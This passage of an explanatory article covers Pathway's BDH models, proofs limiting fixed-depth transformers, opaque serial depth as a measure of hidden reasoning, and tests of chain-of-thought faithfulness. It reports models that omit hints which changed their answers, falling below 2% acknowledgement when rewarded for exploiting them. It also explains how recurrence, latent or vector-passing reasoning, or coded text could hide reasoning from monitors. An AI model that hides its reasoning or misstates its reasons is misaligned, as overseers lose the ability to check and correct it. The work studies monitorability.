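Engdahl and colleagues also report another run with the same score of 118, at $0.00265 per task. A cheaper setting that solved 111 tasks cost $0.00088, still more than the headline figure. They do not reconcile these numbers. At $0.00265, BDH-CQ would cost about a third as much as Luna, not an eleventh. The comparison also sets Pathway's hardware costs against the price OpenAI charges customers, and it compares a system trained for one kind of puzzle with a general language model.

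Pathway describes the audit of the score as independent, but both auditors, Remigiusz Kinas of Bielik AI and Richard Zhong of New York University, co-wrote the BDH-CQ paper. They sent tasks to the running system without access to its weights and got the same score. This confirms that the system gives these answers, but not how it learned to give them, and anyone can look up the public tasks and their solutions.

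ARC Prize keeps a hidden set of tasks for that reason. In *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, it tested HRM, another small brain-inspired model with a striking public score, on hidden tasks and experimented with removing parts of the system. It concluded that the performance came from "an unexpected source". Nobody appears to have published a similar test of BDH-CQ.

### Learning that lasts

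BDH learns while it reads. In one experiment, Engdahl and colleagues invented rules for replacing one colour with another, with up to eight replacements at a time. BDH-CQ worked out the rules from examples and got all 96 test answers right on the first attempt.

Its learning is less reliable when a problem is larger than the examples. The system had to put coloured bars in order of height after seeing examples with two to four bars. It was nearly perfect with five bars, but got 8 of 24 answers right with seven and 1 of 24 with eight. On another set of 24 eight-bar problems, adding one eight-bar example raised the number of correct answers from 0 to 13.

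All of this is in-context learning. An operator could save the state at the end of a session, but it has a fixed size and its older contents fade. For knowledge to last, the model would have to transfer it from the state to the weights, which Pathway has so far left out of scope. Kosowski and colleagues suggest that this transfer would begin after 1,000 to 10,000 tokens, but offer no working method. On the Hugging Face discussion page for *The Dragon Hatchling*, the developers call the transfer "a really nice research area". The home page's claim that BDH "improves itself over time" therefore describes a goal.

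BDH also forgets when developers fine-tune it. Kosowski and colleagues trained a small model with 19 million weights to translate between English and Spanish, then trained one copy on French and another on Portuguese. They joined these two copies into one model with twice as many neurons. The table gives each model's loss when translating out of English, where lower is better.

| Model | Into Spanish | Into French | Into Portuguese |
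|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on Spanish | 0.35 | 2.21 | 2.27 |
| Then trained on French | 2.57 | 0.31 | 2.54 |
| Then trained on Portuguese instead | 1.79 | 2.20 | 0.33 |
| French and Portuguese copies joined | 1.45 | 0.77 | 0.86 |

After training on French, the model was worse at Spanish than the original model had been at French, which it had never been trained on. The typical probability it gave to the right next character fell from about 70% to about 8%. This is catastrophic forgetting, which also occurs in transformers.

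The joined model could translate all three languages into English without further training, which is promising. When translating from English, it mixed the three languages, and one attempt at Spanish read "Ce récent statement está clarificative." A little training on all the language pairs fixed this, much as replay does for a transformer.

A model that keeps learning may also need a training method that uses less memory. Ordinary training traces each error back through the computations for earlier tokens, so it has to store a record of those computations. When Kosowski and colleagues trained BDH without tracing errors back this way, it could still model language to some extent, but it could no longer match concepts between languages.

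Pathway has therefore not removed the training limit that makes lasting knowledge hard to achieve. It argues that long-term memory will not come from "patchy markdown notes", but its own architecture does not yet have a tested way to carry knowledge across many sessions.

### Reading connections instead of text

The case for BDH's transparency rests on connections that each stand for a single concept. Kosowski and colleagues trained an eight-layer model on translations of European Parliament proceedings, then searched its state for connections that could separate sentences about a concept from other sentences. They found one that strengthened at mentions of currencies and another at names of countries. The currency connection reacted to both "British Pound" and "livre sterling".

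To check it, they had ChatGPT write 50 sentences about European currencies and 50 about European politics that did not mention currencies. In about 95% of the 2,500 possible pairs of one currency sentence and one politics sentence, the connection was stronger for the currency sentence. This is good evidence that the connection tracks the topic, but it doesn't show how the connection affects the output, because they didn't vary its strength.

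An auditor could also use the share of active neurons to see when something in the text was new to the model. A different BDH model was given strings in which a random eight-letter word appeared eight times in a row. In its second layer, between 4% and 7.5% of the neurons were active while it memorised the word, but only about 2.5% were active during the repetitions.

These signals have one advantage over a chain of thought, because the state takes part in computing the answer, while a written explanation may leave out what caused the answer. But a strong currency connection shows only that a text involves currencies, not what the model concluded about them. If a model recommended selling pounds, the connection would be strong whether its reason was sound, mistaken or dishonest, while a written step could at least state the reason.

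Pathway has named only a few of the more than a billion possible connections per layer in a model with 32,768 neurons. BDH-GPU also stores the compressed state, so researchers must record the neurons' activity and reconstruct σ to examine a connection. The developers said they planned to publish notebooks for these experiments. In their own comparison, Kosowski and colleagues write that some transformer neurons stand for single concepts, so BDH's advantage may be a matter of degree.

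The fixed connections can also be drawn as a graph, but explaining them is harder. In one part of a small model, with 8,192 neurons, Kosowski and colleagues kept the 46,820 strongest positive connections out of 67 million. The resulting graph had densely connected groups and a few very well-connected neurons, a structure that resembles networks found in nature. Such a graph might help an auditor find which neurons work together, but it doesn't show how much of the model's behaviour would remain without the other 99.9% of the connections.

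BDH-CQ is the harder test because its intermediate reasoning never becomes text. Engdahl and colleagues evaluated it on ConceptARC, which has 160 tasks with three test grids each. It got 78% of the grids right but solved only 59% of the tasks completely. In 52 tasks, it got only one or two of the three grids right. A solver that had found the right rule and could apply it reliably would have got all three.

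An auditor would want to know which rule the system used in these partial failures. The published analysis relies on testing the system with more puzzles and examining its answers, not on reading its connections. BDH-CQ could rotate a small pattern and move it, but never succeeded at swapping two of its colours and moving it. This shows where the system fails, but people could run such tests on any black box. Pathway has not yet shown that an auditor can follow one of BDH-CQ's solutions from start to finish.

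### A small model beside the frontier

BDH-CQ is far less accurate than the best current models. ARC Prize has verified ARC-AGI-1 scores of 98% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, at $0.52 per task, and 97.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Gemini's cost is more than 700 times Pathway's headline figure, so a cheap solver could still be useful for large numbers of simple problems. But BDH-CQ was trained on ARC-style puzzles, while the larger models also write, program and answer questions.

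Engdahl and colleagues write that early experiments confirm transformer-like scaling from 1 billion to 600 billion weights. Such scaling would be much more important than the puzzle score if the models keep the abilities Pathway describes. The claim is one sentence long, and they give no graph, training data or benchmark results to support it. TechRadar's *11X cheaper than ChatGPT* repeats the claim, along with Pathway's plans for mathematics and harder versions of ARC, but adds no independent measurements.

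Pathway also hopes that size will make BDH more predictable. The model grows mainly by adding neurons of the same kind, and Kosowski and colleagues want a theory like those physicists use for large numbers of particles, which would predict a large model's long-term behaviour from tests on small ones. Such a theory would address what the company calls the scientific unknown. So far the researchers have equations for how the neurons interact and a way to enlarge the network uniformly, but no proven limit on how often its reasoning will go wrong.

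Independent assessments remain scarce. *The Dragon Hatchling*, a set of personal notes from Alex Knowledge Base, points out that the 2025 paper is a preprint from Pathway's own researchers, and lists a sceptical review alongside the company's material. A user on the Hugging Face page who adapted BDH to computer vision reports results that "exceeded all expectations". Neither source replaces a controlled comparison at a useful size.

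An outside group could train a BDH and a modern transformer, each with several billion weights, on the same text, then compare their language skills, recall of exact details and forgetting after fine-tuning. Until someone does this, the evidence supports BDH as an alternative to the transformer's growing cache, which is a design limit, but not Pathway's broader claim that transformers are a bad starting point for continual learning, because BDH has not been shown to learn continually either.

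## How much a transformer can compute before it has to write something down

The token bottleneck, the first of Pathway's complaints about transformers, has a basis in mathematics. Theorists have proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can do only a limited number of successive steps of computation before it produces a token, whatever its weights. Better training could not remove this limit, though it could overturn the experimental results that make up most of the evidence so far. Some safety researchers would like to keep the limit.

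### Following a ball under moving cups

Suppose a model reads a list of moves in a shell game and has to say where the ball ends up. The ball starts in position 1. The moves are to swap positions 1 and 2, then 2 and 3, then 1 and 3, then 1 and 2. A person would follow the ball from position 1 to 2, 3, 1 and back to 2. Computer scientists call this state tracking. The state s is the ball's position, and each move x turns the old state into a new one:

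s_t = f(s_{t−1}, x_t)

A transformer can't easily work this way, because information inside it moves only to higher layers until the model writes a token. If the first layer works out where the ball is after one move, the second layer has to track the second move, and the third layer the third. Each move uses one layer, so a model with 32 layers would run out of layers after 32 moves.

A quicker way is to combine moves before knowing where the ball is. The first two swaps together take position 1 to 3, 2 to 1 and 3 to 2, and the last two have the same effect. A ball in position 1 therefore goes to 3 and then to 2. The network can combine all the neighbouring pairs of moves at the same time, then combine the pairs into fours, and so on. Each round doubles the number of moves in each combination, so n moves take about log₂ n rounds, or ten rounds for a thousand moves.

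With three cups, an even better shortcut handles any number of moves with a fixed number of layers. There is probably no such shortcut for five cups, but nobody has proved it.

### What a fixed number of layers can do

William Merrill of New York University and Ashish Sabharwal of the Allen Institute for AI have done much of the work on this question. In *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022), they compared transformers with circuits made of threshold gates. A threshold gate checks whether at least, or at most, a certain number of its inputs are ones. If the rule is "at most 3", the gate outputs no for 110011, which contains four ones.

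The depth of a circuit is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to an output. A problem is in the class TC⁰ if threshold circuits of one fixed depth can solve it for inputs of every length n, using a number of gates that grows no faster than some power of n. These problems suit parallel computing because, with enough processors, the time to solve them hardly depends on the length of the input.

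Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC⁰. Each layer adds, multiplies and compares short numbers, which threshold circuits can do at a small fixed depth, so a fixed number of layers also needs only a fixed depth. The proof assumes that the numbers inside the network have on the order of log n bits, where n is the length of the input. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends the result to far higher precision than is practical, so more precise arithmetic would not remove the limit.

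The proof puts a problem out of reach only if the problem lies outside TC⁰. Theorists believe this about many problems but have rarely proved it. They have not even ruled out that TC⁰ is as large as NP, a class that includes famously hard problems in logic and scheduling. The table separates what is certain from what depends on such unproven beliefs. P contains the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a reasonable time, L those it can solve with very little memory, and NC those that many processors can solve quickly in parallel. NC¹ is a small part of NC.

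| Result | Unproved assumption |
|---|---|
| A transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC⁰ | None |
| It cannot track five cups through arbitrarily many moves | TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹ |
| It cannot always tell whether a path connects two points in a network | TC⁰ is smaller than L |
| It cannot always solve systems of linear equations | TC⁰ is smaller than P |
| With a number of layers that grows as log n, it can track the cups and find the paths | None |
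| With that many layers, it still cannot always solve linear equations | NC is smaller than P |
| A chain of thought of about log n tokens leaves it within TC⁰ | None |

These limits apply to exact answers on sufficiently long inputs. A model could fail on a list of a million moves and still be right about every list a user would type. The 2022 proof also covers only a single pass through the network, so it doesn't establish these limits for a model that reads its own earlier output.

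Merrill and Sabharwal suggest that parallel processing causes these limits. Transformers are quick to train because they can process all the tokens of a training text at once, which is possible only if the processing of each token doesn't depend on the finished result of the one before. Merrill and Sabharwal call this the parallelism tradeoff and speculate that any equally parallel architecture would have similar limits. If so, some of the transformer's proposed successors would have them too. State-space models, for example, carry a running state from token to token, but those with linear updates can compute no more than an ordinary transformer. In its basic form, Pathway's BDH also updates its state linearly, so it probably has similar limits.

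### More layers, wider layers or written steps

The natural remedy is to add layers as the input gets longer. In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) worked out how many layers a transformer needs for two kinds of problem.

One is recognising regular languages, which are patterns that a machine with a fixed number of states can check. The shell game is such a problem for any fixed number of cups. They constructed a transformer that solves it for inputs of up to n tokens with

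4 · ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 layers

where the brackets mean rounding up. By this formula 32 layers are enough for 64 tokens, and 80 layers for 262,144. (The paper's introduction gives 107 and 440,000, which leaves out the rounding.) A large model therefore has enough layers for a very long shell game, even though no fixed number is enough for all of them.

The other problem is whether a path connects two points in a network, which resembles following a chain of inferences. The construction first marks every pair of points with a direct link. It then marks every pair that two marked pairs connect through a third point, which covers paths of up to two links. Repeating this step extends the limit to four links, then eight, and so on. For n points this takes 18 + 2 · ⌈log₂ n⌉ layers, so 32 layers are enough for 128 points and 80 layers for about 2.1 billion.

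The second figure has little practical meaning, because the construction also needs n³ blank tokens as working space. For 128 points that is 2.1 million tokens, about the size of Gemini 1.5 Pro's whole context window. For 2.1 billion points it is about 10²⁸. The construction also lets some tokens attend to later ones, which ordinary language models can't do.

Making the layers wider helps much less. Merrill and Sabharwal show that a transformer of fixed depth stays within TC⁰ even if its width grows as any power of the input length n. A chain of thought whose length grows only as log n doesn't help either.

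Longer chains help because each written token returns a result to the bottom layer. If the model writes down the ball's position after each move, it only has to work out one move at a time. In a separate 2024 paper, Merrill and Sabharwal showed that a chain about as long as the input is enough to recognize any regular language, and that chains whose length grows as a power of the input length let a transformer solve every problem in P. A transformer could track a shell game of a thousand moves with either about ten rounds of combining moves inside the network or about a thousand written steps.

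These constructions show that suitable weights exist, but training might never find them. To check, Merrill and Sabharwal trained ordinary transformers on a version of the five-cup problem. Each token stood for one of 60 ways to rearrange five objects, and after every token the model had to give the combined effect of all the rearrangements so far. The training set had 100 million sequences of up to 1,024 tokens. For each model size, they recorded how far into a sequence the best of several training runs stayed at least 95% accurate.

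With between 6 and 24 layers, the results lay close to a line:

layers = 4.8 · log₂ n − 15.8

Doubling the number of rearrangements a model could handle therefore took about five more layers, close to the four in the construction. On the line, a 24-layer model handles about 310 tokens and a 6-layer model handles 23. Doubling the width of a 6-layer model added only about seven tokens. The agreement with the theory is impressive, but each point is the best of several runs, so the results show what training can find but not how reliably.

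### A secret number and a fishing trip

In *The Topological Trouble With Transformers*, Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026) argue that the same limit causes errors in ordinary conversation. All three work at Google DeepMind, and they take their examples from Google's Gemini models.

In the first example, a user asks Gemini 3 Fast to think of a number between 1 and 100 and to answer guesses only with "higher" or "lower". The model answers "lower" to 60, "lower" to 41 and then "higher" to 70, which no number can satisfy. It could play convincingly without a secret number by staying consistent with its earlier answers, but it would have to keep track of the range that is left.

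Gemini 3 Thinking, which writes a chain of thought, did choose a number, 42, and correctly answered "lower" to a guess of 60. When the user then guessed 42, it answered "lower" again. A shortage of layers is a poor explanation for this. Mozer and colleagues point out that the number was part of the text the model received, so even its lowest layer could read it, and that comparing 42 with 42 takes hardly any computation. Training is a more likely cause, and Mozer and colleagues acknowledge that developers may have trained other models to avoid this particular mistake.

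The second example is about a man called Fred, who takes the day off, gets out his fishing pole and drives to the bank. The user asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether Fred should wear boots or sandals, and the model advised against sandals because he would be at a river bank. The user then asked whether Fred was likely to find an ATM at this bank. The model called it "highly likely", without mentioning that its first answer had assumed a river bank.

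In 2025 Lepori, Mozer and Ghandeharioun studied such errors in Gemma 2 9B, a smaller Google model, with a technique that translates the network's internal vectors into words. In the lower layers, the vector for "bank" was a mixture of the two meanings. The river meaning became dominant only in higher layers. Suppose this happens in layer 6. When the model processes the later question about the ATM, layers 1 to 5 can't use the result, because information never moves down to lower layers. They have only the ambiguous version of "bank", and "ATM" favours the money meaning. The model may settle on an answer before its upper layers can correct the mistake.

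The dialogue doesn't fit this account neatly. Gemini's advice about footwear contained the words "river bank", so the right interpretation was already in the text before the second question. Writing a conclusion down makes it available to every layer of the network, but doesn't guarantee that the model will use it.

Mozer and colleagues concede in a footnote that Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes got the question right and that "newer and more powerful models are much less susceptible to this error". They still see the error as a sign of a fundamental limitation. But the proofs concern inputs that keep getting longer. The fishing story needs only two steps of inference, which is well within the capacity of any modern model. If newer transformers mostly avoid the error, it more likely reflects a limit of training, even though the upward flow of information makes it easier to commit.

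The paper also explains why transformers do as well as they do. They can often look something up in the earlier text instead of keeping track of it. They can also split a state into parts. A model following two characters through a story can update each one's location separately, so the updates for one don't use up layers that the other needs.

### The case for recurrence

Mozer and colleagues concede that a chain of thought gets around the limit, but they object that people settle the meaning of a word like "bank" automatically, and a model should not have to write out its reasoning to do the same. They call this use of written reasoning "a cop out". They write that talking to yourself is normal when you solve a calculus problem, but strange if you need it to remember how two characters in a novel are related. Written reasoning also takes computation and fills the context window.

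They would rather build networks that pass results from the upper layers at one token to the lower layers at the next. The meaning of "bank" would then be available at every layer once the model had worked it out. They think recurrent depth, in which the model runs the same layers several times, isn't enough. It adds more layers, but the state can still only move up through them, so the model eventually runs out of layers if the update rule allows no shortcut.

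True recurrence makes training slow because the network needs the finished result of each token before it can start on the next. It must make a thousand passes in a row to process a thousand tokens of training text, while an ordinary transformer can process them all in one pass. Mozer and colleagues suggest pretraining a model as an ordinary transformer and adding recurrence only towards the end, or passing the state on once per sentence instead of once per token. They also see promise in improved versions of DeltaNet, a design based on the delta rule from the section on the context window. Some of these versions can track more than a transformer can and still be trained in parallel.

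Their paper makes an argument and proposes a research programme, but it reports no experiment in which a recurrent model holds a better conversation than a transformer of the same size.

### Why some researchers want to keep the limit

In 2025 Korbak and colleagues, a large group that included researchers from several AI companies, argued that this same limit makes models easier to monitor. If a transformer can do only a limited number of steps before it produces a token, any longer reasoning has to pass through text, which people or other programs can read. A model that needed a long plan to deceive its operators would have to write some of the plan down. The recurrence that Mozer and colleagues recommend would remove this safeguard.

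To measure the trade-off, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, defined opaque serial depth as the longest run of successive computation that a model can do without passing through something people can read. They count simple operations rather than layers, because it is unclear what counts as a layer in a new design and some layers do much more than others. They treat the whole system as a circuit in which each operation either combines two numbers, for example by adding or multiplying them, or transforms a single number. Whoever is measuring the model then marks the points that people can interpret, which in an ordinary language model are the tokens. The opaque serial depth is the length of the longest path between marked points in the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same thing.

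The example network has one input, two hidden layers of four units each and one output. Operations that can happen at the same time count as one step. Adding four numbers takes two steps, because the circuit can add them in pairs and then add the two sums.

| Part of the network | Successive operations | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | Multiply by a weight (1), apply max(0, z) (1) | 2 |
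| Second hidden layer | Multiply (1), add four numbers (2), apply max(0, z) (1) | 4 |
| Output | Multiply (1), add four numbers (2) | 3 |
| Total | | 9 |

The circuit's size is limited because a gigantic table with the answer to every possible input would otherwise count as a very shallow circuit. Finding the shallowest circuit is usually impossible in practice, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate upper bounds on its depth. For Google's Gemma 3 models, the bounds are 4,490 for the version with 1 billion weights, 6,206 for 4 billion, 8,754 for 12 billion and 11,662 for 27 billion.

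Longer contexts hardly change these bounds. For the largest model, the bound is 11,322 + 20 · log₂ T, where T is the number of tokens in the context, so doubling the context adds 20. A free published program calculates the bounds in seconds, but its results are about 28% higher than those worked out by hand.

They also used the program to suggest that mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token, are shallower than ordinary ones. Their test model had a depth of 4,096, but it also had only 28 layers. In later figures for Gemma 4, the mixture-of-experts version has the higher bound. The 26B A4B version, which uses about 4 billion of its 26 billion weights per token, has a bound of 21,235, compared with 13,750 for the ordinary 31-billion-weight version.

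### How depth grows in other designs

Depth differs far more between architectures than between models of one family. In the table, L is the number of layers, D the length of the vectors, T the number of tokens and C the number of steps in the chain of thought. The formulas show how depth grows and leave out constant factors. The examples assume 60 layers, vectors of length 4,096, 131,072 tokens and 10,000 chain-of-thought steps.

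| Design | Growth of opaque serial depth | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer with a readable chain of thought | L · (log T + log D) | 1,740 |
| Recurrent network | (L + T) · log D | 1.6 million |
| Transformer with a latent chain of thought | C · L · (log T + log D) | 17.4 million |
| Any model with persistent memory that people can't read | No bound in terms of L, T and D | None |

In an ordinary transformer, each token ends one path of computation and starts another, so a longer chain of thought doesn't let the model compute for longer before writing something down. A recurrent network can pass its state from the first token to the last without anyone being able to read it.

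Latent chain of thought goes further. The best-known example, Meta's COCONUT, feeds the last layer's output vector back into the first layer as the next input instead of turning it into a token. This removes the token bottleneck that Pathway complains about. A thousand steps of reasoning then form one continuous computation, a thousand times as deep as a single pass.

An entry in unreadable memory can be the product of any amount of hidden computation, because a model can read the entry, work on it and store the result for next time. Written notes like those in ChatGPT and Claude don't allow this, however long the agent keeps them, but a version of Hope that saved its changed weights between sessions would.

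### Redwood's test for readable text

All of these numbers depend on which points people can read, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave that to judgement. Someone could test whether the text at a given point answers questions about the model's reasoning, or could look at how training shaped it. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has turned the second idea into a rule. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, count a model's output as readable only if it meets three conditions:

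- Pretraining taught the model to produce something people understand at that point, such as text, code or images.
- Nobody has since added new kinds of output, such as vectors or invented tokens with no meaning in human language.
- Nobody has changed the model so that it treats the tokens as some other kind of data, for example as a code for its internal vectors.

They add that training must not trace errors back through the tokens as if the tokens were adjustable numbers, because this could turn them into a code that people can't read.

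The rule's advantage is that a company can apply it before training a model, using only the design and the training plan. Ordinary reinforcement learning never changes the result, but feeding in the sum of several likely tokens' vectors does, because the model never saw such a mixture in pretraining.

Redwood also counts operations differently. It allows any operation on two 32-bit numbers and finds cleverer ways to combine steps, which brings the bound for Gemma 3 1B down from 4,490 to 1,954. Figures from the two papers are therefore not comparable. For a standard transformer, Redwood's estimate is roughly

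L · (4 · ⌈log₂ D⌉ + ⌈log₂ T⌉ + 17)

This gives 4,920 for the model with 60 layers in the table above.

By this measure, open models have deepened slowly. None that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000. Depth has grown roughly as the fourth root of the number of weights a model uses per token, so a model that uses 16 times as many weights is about twice as deep. Sheffield and colleagues expect depth to double every three to four years if training compute keeps growing fivefold each year. Developers have mostly increased reasoning by lengthening chains of thought, which remain readable. The figures for closed models are secret, but Sheffield and colleagues would be surprised if any had more than twice the depth of the deepest open model.

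The design that worries them most is the full-bandwidth transformer, proposed in August 2026. It writes tokens like any other language model, but it also passes vectors from one step to the next, and training shapes those vectors to be useful later. The model could therefore write what looks like a normal chain of thought while carrying on a second line of reasoning that never becomes text. Over 10,000 tokens, the example model's depth would rise from 4,920 to about 49 million, far more than years of ordinary growth would add.

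Running the whole stack of layers several times per token has a milder effect, since three passes only triple the depth. This kind of recurrent depth became a public issue with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

### A model that drafts its whole answer at once

How much DiffusionGemma, a Google model, computes before it writes readable text depends on what counts as readable. It starts with a block of 256 random tokens and revises all of them together, in up to 48 rounds. In each round it calculates token probabilities for every position, keeps the tokens it predicts with fairly high confidence and replaces the rest with new random ones. It also passes on a vector for each position, the average of all token vectors weighted by probability. If a position is 60% "cat" and 40% "dog", the next round receives 0.6 times the vector for "cat" plus 0.4 times the vector for "dog".

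*How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) compares DiffusionGemma with Gemma 4 26B A4B, the ordinary model it came from. If people can't read what passes between rounds, DiffusionGemma's depth is up to 608,016, which is 28.6 times the ordinary model's. If they can, each round counts separately and the depth is 23,571, only 1.1 times the ordinary model's. The larger figure assumes that DiffusionGemma runs all 48 rounds. It normally stops after 12 to 16, which would reduce that figure to about a third.

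To find out which figure is fairer, Engels and colleagues removed information from the vectors. They kept only tokens with a probability above 3% and spread the remaining probability evenly over the others. The model did as well as before on programming, mathematics and science tests, so it didn't seem to need anything hidden in the less likely tokens. In answers to 800 user prompts, more than 85% of the tokens they kept matched or resembled the final token at the same position or a nearby one, even in the first rounds. Most of what passes between rounds is therefore a set of guesses about the answer.

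Keeping the eight most likely tokens at each position also preserved the model's performance, but many of those tokens had no obvious connection to the answer, especially in late rounds. They may be noise, since by then the model has usually settled on one token and the other seven hardly matter. Engels and colleagues say they can't rule out that these tokens carry hidden reasoning.

The two models were about equally easy to monitor on tests of whether another model can detect from the output, for example, that a hint in the prompt changed the answer. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because Engels and colleagues had to leave out six test sets where one or both models didn't show the behaviour being tested, and because DiffusionGemma's answers ran over many blocks, each of which it finishes as ordinary text before starting the next.

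The order of the text within a block can mislead readers about how the model reached its answer. Engels and colleagues asked the model how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800, and told it to give the answer before the reasoning. By the fourth round its best guess was 9. It then filled in the reasoning below and changed the answer to 8, which is correct. The answer comes first in the finished text, but the model had used the reasoning to find it.

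In another test, the model had to continue a sequence of numbers in which each term depends on earlier ones, but write "Gold" wherever a number ended in 3. In one successful attempt, it wrote the 3 in its drafts, used it to work out the later terms that depended on it, and replaced it with "Gold" before the final answer.

Redwood still classes DiffusionGemma as a deep model, because its vectors are not text and pretraining gave them no clear meaning for people. Redwood's rule against mixtures of tokens would apply even to the version that uses only the most likely tokens. Sheffield and colleagues agree that researchers can often interpret these vectors today, but expect this to get harder as models grow. Engels and colleagues have a similar reservation about their own result, because DiffusionGemma's design pushes its vectors towards those for real tokens, and another design, or a great deal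 of reinforcement learning, could make them much harder to read.

### What depth leaves out

Low opaque serial depth limits how long a model's hidden chain of reasoning can be, but not how much the model can compute in a single pass. A wide network can consider thousands of possibilities in parallel without being deeper. Similarly, if many agents built on recurrent models began to exchange vectors instead of text, the total hidden computation could grow enormously while the longest serial path stayed about the same. Sheffield and colleagues suggest tracking the total computation in such a group separately.

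Depth also measures how much room a model has for reasoning, rather than how well it reasons. Two models with the same design have the same depth even if only one has learned to solve hard problems in a single pass. Other researchers measure this skill directly by giving models tasks to answer without writing anything first. These tests are closer to measuring what matters, but they require a finished model, and the results depend on how hard the testers try to bring out its abilities.

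The numbers can also be misleadingly high. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open model, looks unusually deep because each of its 61 layers twice runs a simple repeated calculation that rescales 16 numbers, which accounts for 12,200 steps in total. The calculation contains no trained weights, so almost no reasoning could be hidden in it, and Sheffield and colleagues call the high score a flaw in their definition.

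The most important gap is that the limit guarantees only that long reasoning passes through tokens. Calculations of depth can't settle whether those tokens give the real reasons for an answer. Under Redwood's rule, a chain of thought that has turned into gibberish during reinforcement learning still counts as readable, because the rule depends only on where the tokens came from. A model could also hide a code in ordinary-looking sentences, and theorists have shown that a transformer could in principle do this without anyone being able to detect it. Some evidence from 2025 is reassuring, since models struggled to hide their reasoning from a monitor when researchers gave them tasks they could not do without a chain of thought.

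A transformer's design limits how much it can compute in a single pass, and for long enough inputs no training can remove that limit. How much the limit restricts a model in use depends mostly on how the model is deployed, because an operator can let it write for longer. Doing so takes more time, computing power and space in the context window. Recurrence might reduce these requirements, but then long reasoning would no longer have to appear in the text.

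## Whether a model's stated reasons match its internal computation

A transformer has to write down any reasoning that takes more steps than its layers provide, but it can leave out other things that influenced its answer. Researchers have used two methods to test how faithful models' explanations are. In one, they influence an answer themselves and check whether the model mentions it. In the other, they trace a calculation inside the network and compare it with the model's account.

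### Planting a hint

Suppose a model answers B to a chemistry question. Researchers ask it again but add that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C, and the model switches to C. Nothing else has changed, so the remark probably caused the switch. If the model's chain of thought argues for C from the chemistry and never mentions the professor, its stated reasons leave out the likely cause of its answer.

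Anthropic researchers ran this experiment with six kinds of hint for *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). In the cases where the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%, according to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026). The chains of thought that left the hint out tended to be longer than the others, so the models weren't just being brief. When reinforcement learning taught models to exploit such hints for reward, the models mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time.

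Both models are now old. Young repeated the experiment on 12 models whose weights anyone can download, several of them from early 2026, using 498 multiple-choice questions. The hints always pointed to a wrong answer, and the written hints changed the model's answer in about a third of runs. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether the chain of thought openly relied on the hint. A second method searched for telltale phrases and passed unclear cases to a panel of three other models. The table shows how often, in per cent, each method found an acknowledgement for some of the models.

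| Model | Weights used per token | Claude as judge | Phrase search and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 37 billion | 89.9 | 97.6 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 32 billion | 81.0 | 71.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 74.8 | 94.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 27 billion | 68.3 | 98.9 |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B | 9 billion | 60.9 | 67.4 |
| QwQ-32B | 32 billion | 56.3 | 66.5 |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | Undisclosed | 39.7 | 37.1 |

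DeepSeek-R1's acknowledgement rate is nearly twice what it was in 2025, but the difference reflects the experiment more than the model. Young used blunter hints, one of which told the model to use a leaked answer, and probably a broader definition of acknowledgement. The two methods of detecting acknowledgement also gave very different results for the professor hint, with Claude finding it in 53.9% of cases and the other method in 97.3%. A chain of thought that mentions the professor's opinion and then argues separately for the same answer contains the right phrase, but it still misrepresents why the model chose that answer. In some cases the hint may have had no effect, because a model whose answers vary can give the suggested one by chance.

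Models acknowledged the hint 79.4% of the time when it was an answer obtained through unauthorised access, but only 35.5% of the time when it was that they had given the same answer in an earlier conversation. A monitor that reads chains of thought may therefore be better at catching obvious cheating than a model that is going along with somebody.

Users who see only the final answer are much less likely to see the hint mentioned. A rough keyword count found a mention of it in about 87.5% of the chains of thought and 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young describes this gap as suppression, but the prompt asked the models to select one option, so there was little reason for the final answers to discuss where the choice came from.

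*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) reports another experiment, in which researchers inserted a sentence into a model's thinking that gave a reason to leave out an expected name, such as Einstein's. Some reasons were mild and others were outrageous, including a declared hatred of humans. The inserted text affected the output, and the models did not disclose it. A chain of thought can therefore be a real cause of an answer even when the model's later explanation is wrong.

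### How a model adds 36 and 59

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) contains the best-known comparison between a model's explanation and its internal steps. The researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59. They traced the calculation by replacing parts of the network with a more readable approximation and following which internal signals contributed to the answer.

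The model used two paths at once. One estimated the sum at around 92. The other used only the final digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum must end in 5. The model answered 95, the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5. When the researchers asked how it had done the sum, it described the method taught in school, which is to add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, and then add the tens.

Training explains the mismatch between the model's explanation and its computation. During pretraining, gradient descent strengthens whichever internal route makes "95" more probable. The explanation is separate text with its own loss. In the training data, answers to "How did you add those?" come from people who carried the 1. A model that truthfully described its two paths would give those answers a low probability, which would increase its loss.

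Later training doesn't supply the missing information either, because no one compares the model's account with its computation at any stage. The people who write example answers for fine-tuning can't see inside the network. Reinforcement learning that scores only the final answer favours any chain of thought that led to a correct answer, regardless of what the chain of thought left out.

### People who misreport their reasons

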